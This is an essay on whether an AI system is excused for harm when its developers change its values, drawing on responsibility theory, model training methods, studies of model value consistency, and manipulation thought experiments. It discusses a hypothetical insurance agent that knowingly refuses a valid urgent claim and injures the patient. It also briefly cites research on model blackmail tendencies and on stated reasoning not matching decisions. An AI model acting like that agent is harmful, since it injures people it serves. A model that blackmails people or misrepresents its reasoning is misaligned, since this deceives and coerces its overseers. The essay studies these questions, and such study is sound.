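# Whether an AI system is excused for harm when its developers altered its values

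## What is an excuse, and how do developers alter an AI system's values?

The developers of an AI system largely decide what it will put first when two aims conflict, and they can change those priorities after the system has gone into use. If the system then harms someone by acting on the priorities its developers gave it, it may have an excuse, since the priorities came from somebody else, and the blame may pass to the developers. It may also have no excuse, or it may be something that nobody can sensibly blame, in which case it needs no excuse. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about human beings, using imagined people whose values a hypnotist or a brain surgeon has replaced, and criminal courts face a version of it when defendants plead brainwashing. Applying any of this to machines requires clarity about what counts as an excuse and what developers do to a system when they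 change its values.

### The conditions of responsibility

Someone is morally responsible for something, in the sense used here, if they are open to praise or blame for having done it. "Culpable" and "blameworthy" both mean deserving blame for a wrong. Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that she deserves blame for it.

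Philosophers usually state what more it takes as a short list of conditions, and the commonest entries are control, knowledge and intention.

Control means that the act came from the agent and not from a shove, a seizure or a gun at the head. Many philosophers once thought this required that the agent could have done something else. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Black wants Jones to perform an action and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers, but Jones performs it on his own and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black can know beforehand what Jones will do only if something already settles it, and that whether people are responsible for actions settled in advance is the question in dispute. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility depends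 on why the agent in fact acted, and whether he acted for reasons of his own. This matters for altered values because it is unclear whether reasons that someone else installed are the agent's own.

The knowledge condition concerns whether the agent knew what it was doing, what would probably follow, and, on many accounts, that doing it was wrong. Knowing that an act is wrong is separate from the other two kinds of knowledge, because a person can accurately predict an injury without understanding why injuring people is bad.

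Intention is the least essential of the three. People generally blame someone more for a deliberate injury than for an accidental one, but they also blame careless drivers, who intend no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists causal contribution, awareness of the consequences and free choice, but not intention.

### Justification, excuse and exemption

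Most pleas against blame work by denying one of these conditions, but some do not. In his lecture "A Plea for Excuses", reprinted in *Philosophical Papers* (1961), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. A person accused of doing something bad offers a justification if he accepts responsibility but denies that it was bad. He offers an excuse if he admits that it was bad but denies that he was fully responsible, or responsible at all. In Austin's example, someone who drops a tea-tray has a justification if he did it on purpose because a quarrel was about to break out, and an excuse if he did it because of a wasp.

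Austin also warned that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. An excuse can therefore reduce blame without removing it, and any answer about altered values has to allow for that. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both exculpate, whereas diplomatic immunity does not. A diplomat whom no court can try may still be guilty. Similarly, software does not have an excuse just because no court can punish it.

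The second distinction comes from P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson sorted the considerations that remove resentment, the feeling people have towards someone who has treated them with ill will or indifference. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" leave the agent's standing unchanged, but show that this particular injury did not express the disregard it seemed to. Pleas such as "He's only a child" are reasons to see the agent differently and to suspend both resentment towards him and the demand for goodwill behind it. Strawson called the resulting stance the objective attitude, in which one sees the agent as something to manage, treat or train, and can no longer really quarrel with him. Later writers, following Gary Watson, use "excuse" for pleas about the particular act and "exemption" for pleas about the agent. A small child who breaks something has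 an exemption, which also covers other things the child breaks.

Altered values fit this scheme awkwardly. Strawson put "His mind has been systematically perverted" in the same group as childhood, and listed "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion" nearby. Both seem to describe someone whose values another person has changed. But hypnosis wears off, and Strawson allowed that some pleas in this group suspend resentment only for the time of the action. He took seriously the odd phrase "He wasn't himself", explaining that people do not resent the man he is for what was done by "the man he is not".

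A defender of an altered agent might make either of two claims. The first is that the alteration left the agent unable to understand and respond to moral demands, which exempts it for as long as the damage lasts. The second, more contested claim is that the agent kept this ability and only its priorities changed, but that it still has an excuse for particular acts. This would be an unusual excuse, since the agent may have known exactly what it was doing and meant to do it.

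### Three senses of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that moral practice contains three conceptions of responsibility. This report has so far used "responsible" in a single sense.

- An act is *attributable* to an agent when it shows something about the agent's character, so that words like "cruel" or "generous" apply.
- An agent is *answerable* for an act when others can ask for the reasons the agent took to justify it, and assess those reasons.
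- An agent is *accountable* when the act flouts a basic demand of some relationship and the agent is therefore open to sanction, which includes angry words as well as punishment.

According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties each of the three kinds of responsibility to a different quality of the agent: character, judgment or regard for others. On this theory, an agent can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

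Shoemaker's evidence is largely examples. In one, a woman still cares about a former husband who treated her horribly. Her devotion is attributable to her because it reflects something about who she is, but she is not answerable for it because she cannot justify it. He distinguishes answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George buys Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that she treats him as answerable in the first story and as accountable in the second.

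Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denies that there are three senses of responsibility and keeps only answerability. Smith points out that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does, yet nobody who knows she has it calls her a coward for staying indoors out of a fear of contamination. A condition can therefore explain someone's conduct without making her responsible for it. Smith also imagines that Martha one year loses her temper with George about the flowers. George has done nothing new, so he can hardly have acquired a new kind of responsibility. The stories differ in how badly he behaved and how strongly Martha reacts.

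Smith's point about George seems right, but it doesn't answer a better reason for keeping accountability separate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a debate between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Suppose a man's brutal upbringing made it extremely hard for him to learn respect for other people, and he now acts with contempt for them. Wolf held that merely attributing the contempt to him is a superficial judgment, and that deeper blame requires that he could have formed better values. Watson replied that the judgment is already serious because it concerns what the man stands for. He agreed with Wolf, though, that sanctions raise a question of fairness that judgments of character do not, and that the man's upbringing may be a reason to soften the sanctions. This reason depends on the agent's history rather than the temper of the person blaming him, so the example of the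 flowers does not count against it.

If Watson is right, an excuse can defeat accountability but leave attributability in place. Altered values are an obvious candidate for such an excuse, because it might be unfair to punish an agent for priorities that someone else gave it, even if the act reflects what the agent is now like. One might instead hold that the new priorities don't reflect the agent's own character, but that the agent still has to answer for them because it can state its reasons. On Smith's view, responsibility can't be split in these ways. The agent is either answerable for the act or not responsible for it at all, although the severity of the response can still vary.

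### How a language model gets its dispositions, and how developers change them

Most of the AI systems that people now ask these questions about are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that its developer sets by training. Developers shape such a model's behaviour in five main ways.

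*Pretraining* comes first. The developer starts with random parameters and has the model predict what comes next throughout an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text that actually followed slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well and has no settled character. Pretraining changes every parameter, and undoing it makes little sense because that would only restore the random parameters.

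The developer then trains the model *on feedback or written principles*. In the feedback method, people or other models compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the other method, the developer writes down what it wants, has a model judge or revise answers using that text, and trains on the results. Some developers publish their principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, and the constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026 both state which considerations should take priority when they conflict. This stage changes the parameters again and produces most of a model's recognisable priorities. The developer can undo these changes exactly by restoring a copy saved beforehand.

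*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. The technique may be the same as in the previous stage, but fine-tuning starts with a working system that already has its own dispositions, and anyone with suitable access can do it, not just the original developer. A firm that changes a model somebody else developed is a downstream modifier. Fine-tuning also changes parameters, although some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small added set, which the modifier can later remove. Otherwise, the sure way to undo fine-tuning is again to restore a saved copy. Training the model in the opposite direction is less reliable, since it may restore the old behaviour in the situations someone thought to test and leave differences elsewhere.

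A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation begins, such as "You work for an airline; do not discuss competitors". It changes the model's input but not its parameters, so if the operator deletes the instructions, the next conversation runs without them.

The fifth way is *direct adjustment of internal activations*, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers compare the activations on texts that display a trait with those on texts that do not, to find a pattern associated with the trait. They can add or subtract that pattern while the model runs to make the trait stronger or weaker in its output. This does not change the model's parameters, and the effect ends when they stop.

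If altering values means changing the goals or priorities that an existing agent acts on, pretraining does not count, because there is no earlier agent whose priorities could change. Fine-tuning a finished system can alter its values. Training on feedback falls somewhere between creating an agent and altering one. A system prompt is also hard to classify, because it may give the system an instruction without changing its values, as when a manager tells an employee to save money.

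Applied to a language model, "values" here means only a stable disposition to rank some outcomes above others and to act on that ranking across many situations. A chess program also ranks positions, and nobody morally blames it for its moves. This definition leaves open whether the system understands why an outcome is good or bad, whether it would stand by its ranking after examining it, and whether it cares about or feels anything.

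### The claims agent

In an invented case that combines these elements, an insurer uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to decide urgent claims for medical treatment. The developer trained the agent to approve valid claims, and at first it does. Later the developer fine-tunes it to prioritize keeping the insurer's costs down. When a valid urgent claim then comes in, the agent correctly writes in its working notes that refusing it will probably injure the claimant, but refuses it anyway. The claimant goes without the treatment and is injured as a result.

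The usual defences do not help the agent. It predicted the consequences accurately, so it cannot claim to have been mistaken about them. It refused because of how it ranked the outcomes, not because of a slip or malfunction. Nobody interfered with the system when it made the decision, and since the claim was valid, the insurer's savings hardly justify the refusal. Perhaps such a system, like a small child, cannot be culpable for anything, in which case the agent is not to blame. If it can be culpable, its one remaining defence is that its developer gave it the priorities it acted on. Does that excuse the agent, wholly or in part, and how much of the blame falls on the developer?

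## Can an AI system be culpable at all?

If the claims agent could never deserve blame for anything, there would be no blame for an excuse to remove. The agent would have been exempt even before the developer changed its priorities, and it would be just as blameless if it had come to put costs before patients on its own. The fact that its developer altered its values would therefore be irrelevant. Similarly, a two-year-old who hits somebody is not to blame, whether or not her brother told her to do it.

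Philosophers usually discuss this as a question of moral agency. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Those who deny that AI systems are moral agents mostly argue that the systems feel nothing, cannot be punished, or do not understand morality.

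### Consciousness

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience at all. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies who give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, and asks whether they would be moral agents. She thinks not, and she thinks that algorithms resemble them in the relevant way. Her argument comes to this:

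1. An agent can be culpable only if it can act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons, and only a being that feels can value things.
3. AI systems do not feel.
4. So no AI system can be culpable.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. People who consider hurting someone remember being hurt, and may flinch at the thought. For a system that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each. On this view, the claims agent doesn't care about the patient's injury or the insurer's money, and only gives the injury a low number and the money a high one.

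Véliz admits that she cannot prove the third premise, just as she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient, but she allows that caution may be warranted if machines come to resemble people much more closely.

Semler disputes the second premise. Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these don't feel like anything. Believing that Switzerland is a country is one example. Pain is a harder case, because people learn part of what they know about it by feeling it. But an agent that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations, since people judge it wrong to hurt an octopus without having any idea what its suffering is like.

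Such examples are limited, as Semler acknowledges, because everyone in them feels something. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, and accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. No known being understands morality without any such experience, so Semler calls the view that one could partly speculative and tries to shift the burden of proof by asking why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough. Semler sees no good reason not to hold responsible a hypothetical zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim, but concedes that this argument does not defeat theories of responsibility built around emotion, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's.

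Another reply appeals to ordinary practice. Small children and people with dementia are conscious, but nobody holds them fully responsible, so consciousness is not sufficient for culpability. This does not contradict Véliz, who claims only that sentience is necessary. People also blame a company that dumps sewage in a river without supposing that the company has experiences, which suggests that consciousness is not necessary either. This is a stronger objection, but companies consist of conscious people, and perhaps a company can deserve blame only because those people can.

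Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One objection is that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. This somewhat weakens the argument, because people have hardly any settled practice of treating non-humans as moral agents, apart from companies and other groups. Another objection is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. For example, people competently call things gold without testing them, but something must still have the right chemistry to be gold.

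### Punishment

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer. On his argument, an agent can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and it can be punished only if it can suffer. Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* extends this argument to praise and censure, on the grounds that they make sense only towards beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Véliz agrees that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

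Véliz's argument ties deserving blame too closely to the possibility of punishment. A murderer who dies before the police find him can't be punished, but he is no less guilty. A defender of the argument can answer that the murderer was at least the kind of being that can suffer, but then the argument rests on the machine's lack of sentience, and the point about punishment adds nothing. Courts also fine companies, which feel nothing themselves, though this is a weaker counterexample because a fine hurts the people who own the company or work for it, and a machine has no such people inside it.

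Even if the argument succeeds, it may remove only one kind of responsibility. On Watson's view of sanctions, a system that no one could fairly sanction might still reveal its character through its actions. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reports that Daniel Tigard uses Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to make a similar point about machines. A machine that lacks regard for others would not be accountable, but it might be answerable if it can make evaluative judgments. The claims agent could then be callous, or owe an explanation of its reasons, without being a proper target for anger.

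Gogoshin goes further and argues that a robot that reliably follows moral rules could be a morally responsible agent. People cannot see each other's motives, so praise and blame work mainly on behaviour. Suppose a man stays at a sports bar instead of keeping his promise to help a friend move. He already had a moral reason to keep it, and the friend's resentment adds an unpleasant experience that he will want to avoid next time. Gogoshin concludes that blaming practices require only the ability to conform, which a machine could have even if it acquired that ability without unpleasant experiences. But Gogoshin also accepts that this standard is lower than the one used in debates about free will, which concern fairness and desert. Since being culpable means deserving blame, the lower standard does not settle whether the claims agent could be culpable.

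### Understanding moral reasons

Another argument that machines cannot be culpable does not depend on any claim about consciousness, although Véliz combines the two. Its first premise is that a culpable agent must be able to recognize moral reasons as reasons and act on them. Its second is that a machine only follows rules or reproduces patterns in its data, which is not the same as recognizing reasons.

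Almost everyone in the debate accepts the requirement itself, which philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. Semler divides it into three abilities. The agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons for or against an act, and be able to decide differently when the reasons are different. The claims agent noticed that its refusal would probably injure the patient. It is unclear from its notes whether it treated the injury as a reason against refusing. One would have to look at other cases to find out whether, for example, it would have paid if the patient had been about to die.

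Some philosophers defend the claim about machines by arguing that no one could write morality down as rules. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no set of rules would let a person without moral judgment do the right thing in every situation, and that a machine has only rules. Véliz gives the example of a programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering and might tell it not to make people cry, but then it won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but other exceptions will be missing. Semler replies that this is a complaint about how people program machines. It has less force against language models, whose developers may write general principles but do not write a rule for each case.

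In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies the argument to language models. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, which it can do only if its thoughts mean something to it. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet holds that a language model's outputs have only this borrowed meaning. The model draws each piece of text at random from the likely ones, so two runs can differ, but he does not count a random draw as a choice. Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer produce those steps in the same way, so he does not think they deliberate either.

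Keshet is right that randomness does not turn an output into a choice. But describing how a system works at the lowest level does not show that it fails to respond to reasons, since a cell-by-cell description of a brain would not include reasons either. He allows that a physical system can have thoughts that mean something to it, so he needs an argument that a trained model cannot. He argues, drawing on John Searle and Stevan Harnad, that symbols connected only to other symbols mean nothing to the system that handles them. Some models now process images and sound as well as text, but Keshet answers that they still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that are not there. These are faults of existing models, and better ones might not have them.

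### The functional case

Functionalists judge an agent by what its internal states do, regardless of what those states are made of or whether they feel like anything. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended an early version of this view in 2004, which they called "mind-less morality". As Véliz explains their view, an agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Their claim is therefore weaker than its name suggests, because a machine could be the source of an evil without being blameworthy. Véliz rejects this separation of accountability from responsibility, and holds that calling something a moral agent already implies that it can be praised or blamed appropriately.

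Christian List made a stronger claim in 2021. According to Gogoshin's summary, List holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make normative judgments about its options and respond correctly to them, can get the information those judgments require, and has enough control to choose between the options. Companies can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees. If offices and procedures can do this, List sees no reason to rule out in advance that a machine could.

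The claims agent does fairly well by this list. It had the information, and nothing stopped it from approving the claim. But we lack evidence that it can judge a refusal to be wrong, rather than just costly or harmful, and act on that judgment.

The comparison with companies has a weak point here. Gudmunsen imagines a trade union that protects workers outside the union because it would be wrong to look after only its own. The union responds to this reason because some of its members saw it and persuaded the rest. A union of psychopaths with the same voting procedure would not respond in the same way. A compliance department similarly works because people in it can recognize a wrong when they see one. Gudmunsen does not think that a machine could never have an equivalent ability, only that it has to get it from somewhere else. (Whether a company can also escape its founders' design in a way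 that a machine cannot is a separate dispute.)

### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen uses a thought experiment to show where a machine might get it. In the distant future, computer scientists collect a database of moral decisions that people have made over hundreds of years. Each entry records the facts of the situation and what the person did. The Moral Decision Machine gathers the facts of its own situation, searches for an entry that matches in every relevant respect, and does what the person did. If the situation changes significantly, it searches again.

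Suppose a machine has to negotiate with a hostage-taker. It registers the number of hostages, the entrances to the building, the time of night and the hostage-taker's history, finds a similar past negotiation, and repeats that negotiator's actions. If moral reasons depend on such facts, as many philosophers believe, then the machine's conduct follows the moral reasons as well as a human negotiator's does. The machine does this without emotions, consciousness or an evolutionary history, and without anyone having reduced morality to rules, so Gudmunsen concludes that reasons-responsiveness requires none of these.

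One objection is that the machine would be erratic. It could copy a cautious negotiator for an hour and then, when the hostage-taker fails to surrender, copy a reckless one and storm the building. Gudmunsen replies that most negotiators respond to similar reasons, so the machine would seem odd but not incompetent. Another objection is that the machine's judgment is not its own. Gudmunsen replies that the database is like a calculator, which a person can use while still acting for her own reasons, and that the database is as much a part of the machine as a brain is part of a person.

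This second reply is not convincing. Someone with a calculator understands why she wants the sum, but Gudmunsen grants that the machine might not be able to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts on. Yet Gudmunsen later credits it with moral understanding because it responds to those reasons adequately. The example does show that we can imagine a machine without feelings acting as a responsible person would and adjusting when the facts change. In Semler's terms, though, only the people in the database treated anything as counting for or against an act.

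Gudmunsen doesn't think the machine is responsible either, but for a different reason, which is that it defers to others on moral questions. Alison Hills's example of moral deference is Eleanor, who likes meat, learns that eating it raises moral questions, and simply accepts a reliable friend's word that it is wrong. Many philosophers think something is wrong with this kind of deference, but they disagree about what. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks understanding and might not realize that her friend's claim also applies to chicken. Others think the only problem is that it is hard to tell whose moral judgment to trust. Andreas Mogensen thinks that borrowed moral beliefs fail to express a person's true self. Gudmunsen applies Mogensen's explanation to the machine, whose only moral outlook is taken from the people in its records. Its acts therefore do not come from values of its own, and it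 is not responsible for them.

Gudmunsen thinks that systems which learn from supervisors' approval do defer, and that models which learn from human text are a borderline case. But the Moral Decision Machine looks up a person's decision every time it acts, whereas a language model trained on human feedback has parameters shaped by past human judgments and responds to cases that none of those people had seen. In this respect it resembles someone whose teachers formed her outlook years ago more than it resembles Eleanor. Gudmunsen notes that critics of moral deference usually don't object to children taking their moral beliefs from others. If Gogoshin is right, adults also keep conditioning each other with praise and blame. Learning from other people's approval cannot by itself make an agent deferential, because then nobody would be responsible.

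Mogensen's explanation also fits these models badly. Pretraining does not produce a true self, so training on feedback does not replace one. Either the priorities a model acquires from feedback are the nearest thing it has to its own, or it has no self for its acts to express. In the second case, the model is not responsible because it lacks a self, not because it is deferential.

A person who got her values from her teachers presumably differs from Eleanor because she can now question what they taught her. The claims agent would need a similar ability. If it could recognize that its training had given too little weight to patients' injuries, and could pay a claim for that reason, it would not merely be deferring to its developer. The charge of mere deference would be correct if no fact about any patient could lead it to do this. Gudmunsen argues more generally that designers impose their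 own moral reasons on whatever they design, but that argument is about design, not feedback in particular.

### What current models can do

Evidence about present systems bears first on whether they have stable values at all, a more basic question than understanding. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise its answers cannot reflect a ranking of wrongs. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They measured the probability of each answer directly instead of asking repeatedly.

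In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give the answer that fitted the ranking a probability of at least 90 per cent. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easier test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, similar to that of most people. But for most of these models, the average matched none of the separate sets. Studies that report only averages can therefore make a model's values look much steadier than they are.

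These results call for some caution because the researchers ran the models without the step-by-step reasoning that many systems now do before answering, and other studies have found that models reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. People also reverse some moral choices when the order changes, and nobody exempts them from blame because of this.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested something closer to the claims agent. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a decision whether to act. In one, an environmental monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer on a small budget. The researchers rewrote each scenario in five ways that kept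 every morally relevant fact, and also raised the stakes in five steps.

No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted a model's rate of taking the action by 99 percentage points. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. Libert and colleagues also cite an experiment in which calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using a name had a larger effect on its tendency to blackmail people than removing its explicit goal conflict.

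The 99-point shift is the largest the researchers found, not a typical one, and they chose dilemmas in which both courses of action were defensible. The claims agent faced no such dilemma, because the claim was valid and urgent. A model might be inconsistent in hard cases but consistent in clear ones, and fine-tuning for one narrow task might make it more consistent still. But if the wording of a claim decides whether the agent pays it, the agent is not weighing costs against injuries. Its developer would have changed its behaviour in some situations and not in others, and it would be misleading to call that a change in its values.

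Researchers also cannot learn what a model values simply by asking it. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' reported values did not predict their later judgments. A sound explanation is not much better evidence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that nothing in these models' design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant facts. So when the claims agent writes that a refusal will probably injure the patient, its notes show that it can produce the prediction, but not what part the prediction played in its decision.

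Researchers have also rarely tested whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a case on their own. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use ready-made scenarios with these features already highlighted, and score only the verdict. A model handling a real insurance file would have to notice the danger to the patient without such help. Kilov and colleagues propose testing separately whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, connects them with moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and notices when it needs more information.

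A model's moral judgments can also differ from its conduct. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared people and language models on patients whose smoking, drinking, drug use or diet had harmed their health. The models held patients responsible for their behaviour about as much as people did, but refused to act on that assessment in healthcare decisions. A model's judgments about responsibility are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, though this need not be a failing, since there are good reasons not to let blame decide who gets treatment.

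Recent philosophical assessments mostly conclude that current systems are not moral agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that they lack genuine agency because they work within pre-programmed objectives and cannot reflect critically on themselves, though they do not rule out that future systems might. "Pre-programmed" is a poor description of how a language model gets its priorities, but the point about self-reflection does not depend on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that current language models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation and concern for others. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that other philosophers think a system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organization were complex enough. Behdadi and Munthe think this dispute is stuck, and would rather ask how far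 to include machines in human practices of responsibility. That may be the better question for policy, but it cannot replace the question of whether machines deserve blame, because blaming them could be useful even if none deserved it.

### Disputed in principle or merely unproven

Two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it must feel something to be culpable. They could also disagree about whether using moral concepts correctly amounts to understanding them, whether the system's states mean anything to the system itself, and whether an agent that cannot suffer can deserve sanctions. Better test results would not resolve these disagreements because they concern what culpability requires.

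Other capacities are unproven in current models, but nobody has shown that a machine could not have them. They include a stable ranking of values, decisions that depend on the morally relevant facts rather than on how a case is worded, the ability to question priorities acquired in training, and stated reasons that match the real causes of a decision. Researchers can look for all of these, and newer models may do better than those tested so far.

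A claims agent running on one of today's models would therefore probably be exempt from blame for the patient's injury, even on a theory that does not require consciousness, and whether or not the developer had changed its priorities. That change could excuse the agent only if the agent had the capacities that culpability requires, and for now one has to assume that it has them to ask whether it is excused.

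## Is a person excused when someone else has changed their values?

Most adults have the capacities that culpability requires, so philosophers can ask whether changed values excuse a person without first having to assume that the person has those capacities. They usually use manipulation cases, thought experiments in which someone gives an existing agent new values and the agent then acts on them. The agent knows what she is doing, reasons normally and approves of her own motives. If she still seems blameless, the obvious explanation is how she acquired her values, since she acted from neither ignorance nor force.

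### Ann, Beth and Sally

The best-known case is in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works all day because that is how she has decided to live. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but easygoing, with many interests outside philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann. He has scientists find out what drives Ann, secretly give Beth the same values, and remove any of Beth's old values that would compete with them. Beth now wants to work all day too. When she thinks this over, she approves of it wholeheartedly, because she is judging it by her new values.

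Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells the story with Beth as a student. Her professor first tries to talk her out of her hobbies and friendships. When that fails, he has neuroscientists change her priorities. Afterwards she considers the reasons on both sides and skips a camping trip to study. If the professor had persuaded her instead, hardly anyone would doubt that the decision was hers, even if she had ended up with the same priorities.

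Mele thinks Ann runs her own life and Beth does not, although their minds are now alike in every respect that seems relevant. He concluded that autonomy depends partly on a person's past. But Beth's long hours hurt nobody, and someone who does not run her own life might still deserve blame for what she does. John Martin Fischer argues that people are reacting to manipulated agents' lack of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy (as reported in De Marco and Cyr, 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*).

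Mele's later cases are directly about blame. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings about it, so he deliberately rid himself of the misgivings. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Until last night, Sally was one of the kindest people on earth and would never have considered seriously hurting anyone. While she slept, psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's but left her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values. She sees no good reason to resist it if she can get away with the killing, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is to blame and Sally is not.

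Perhaps the kind Sally no longer exists and the killer is a different person, much as Strawson's "He wasn't himself" suggests. Mele and others reply that a person can survive such a change, and Sally does remember her whole life. Even if the killer were a different person, that would clear only the old Sally. The new Sally would still have acted on values the psychologists gave her, and we would still not know whether she was to blame.

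If the usual judgment about Sally is correct, responsibility depends partly on how an agent acquired its values. This view is called historicism. Structuralists hold that only the agent's condition at the time of the act matters. Most defenders of either view are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Derk Pereboom has used manipulation cases to argue that compatibilism is false, and historicists and structuralists are therefore both mistaken.

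### Professor Plum

Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In all of them Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. He does not act out of character or on an irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, he would respond sensibly if his reasons were different, and he is generally able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Only the source of his selfishness varies. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarizes the stories as follows:

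- *Controlled Plum.* Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him by a technology like radio. They produce his every state, moment by moment, and so make him reason his way to the killing.
- *Programmed Plum.* Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, and in his circumstances this makes it inevitable that he will kill White.
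- *Trained Plum.* Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him to be just as selfish, at an age when he could do nothing about it.
- *Ordinary Plum.* Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing, and is just as selfish. Earlier physical causes determine everything that happens in his world, including the killing.

Controlled Plum seems blameless. Pereboom argues that each later story changes nothing that matters. The programmers do their work earlier than the controllers, but a delay is not a reason to blame Plum. Strict parents are a less strange cause than programmers, but strangeness is irrelevant too. And ordinary Plum differs from trained Plum only in that determining causes operate everywhere in his world and not just in his childhood. The argument is then:

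1. Controlled Plum is not responsible for the killing.
2. No difference between one story and the next affects responsibility.
3. So ordinary Plum is not responsible either.
4. The best explanation of why none of the Plums is responsible is that causes beyond his control determined his decision.
5. So nobody whose decisions such causes determine is responsible for them.

If this is right, Sally has an excuse, but not because somebody altered her. If determinism is true, Chuck and everybody else have the same excuse.

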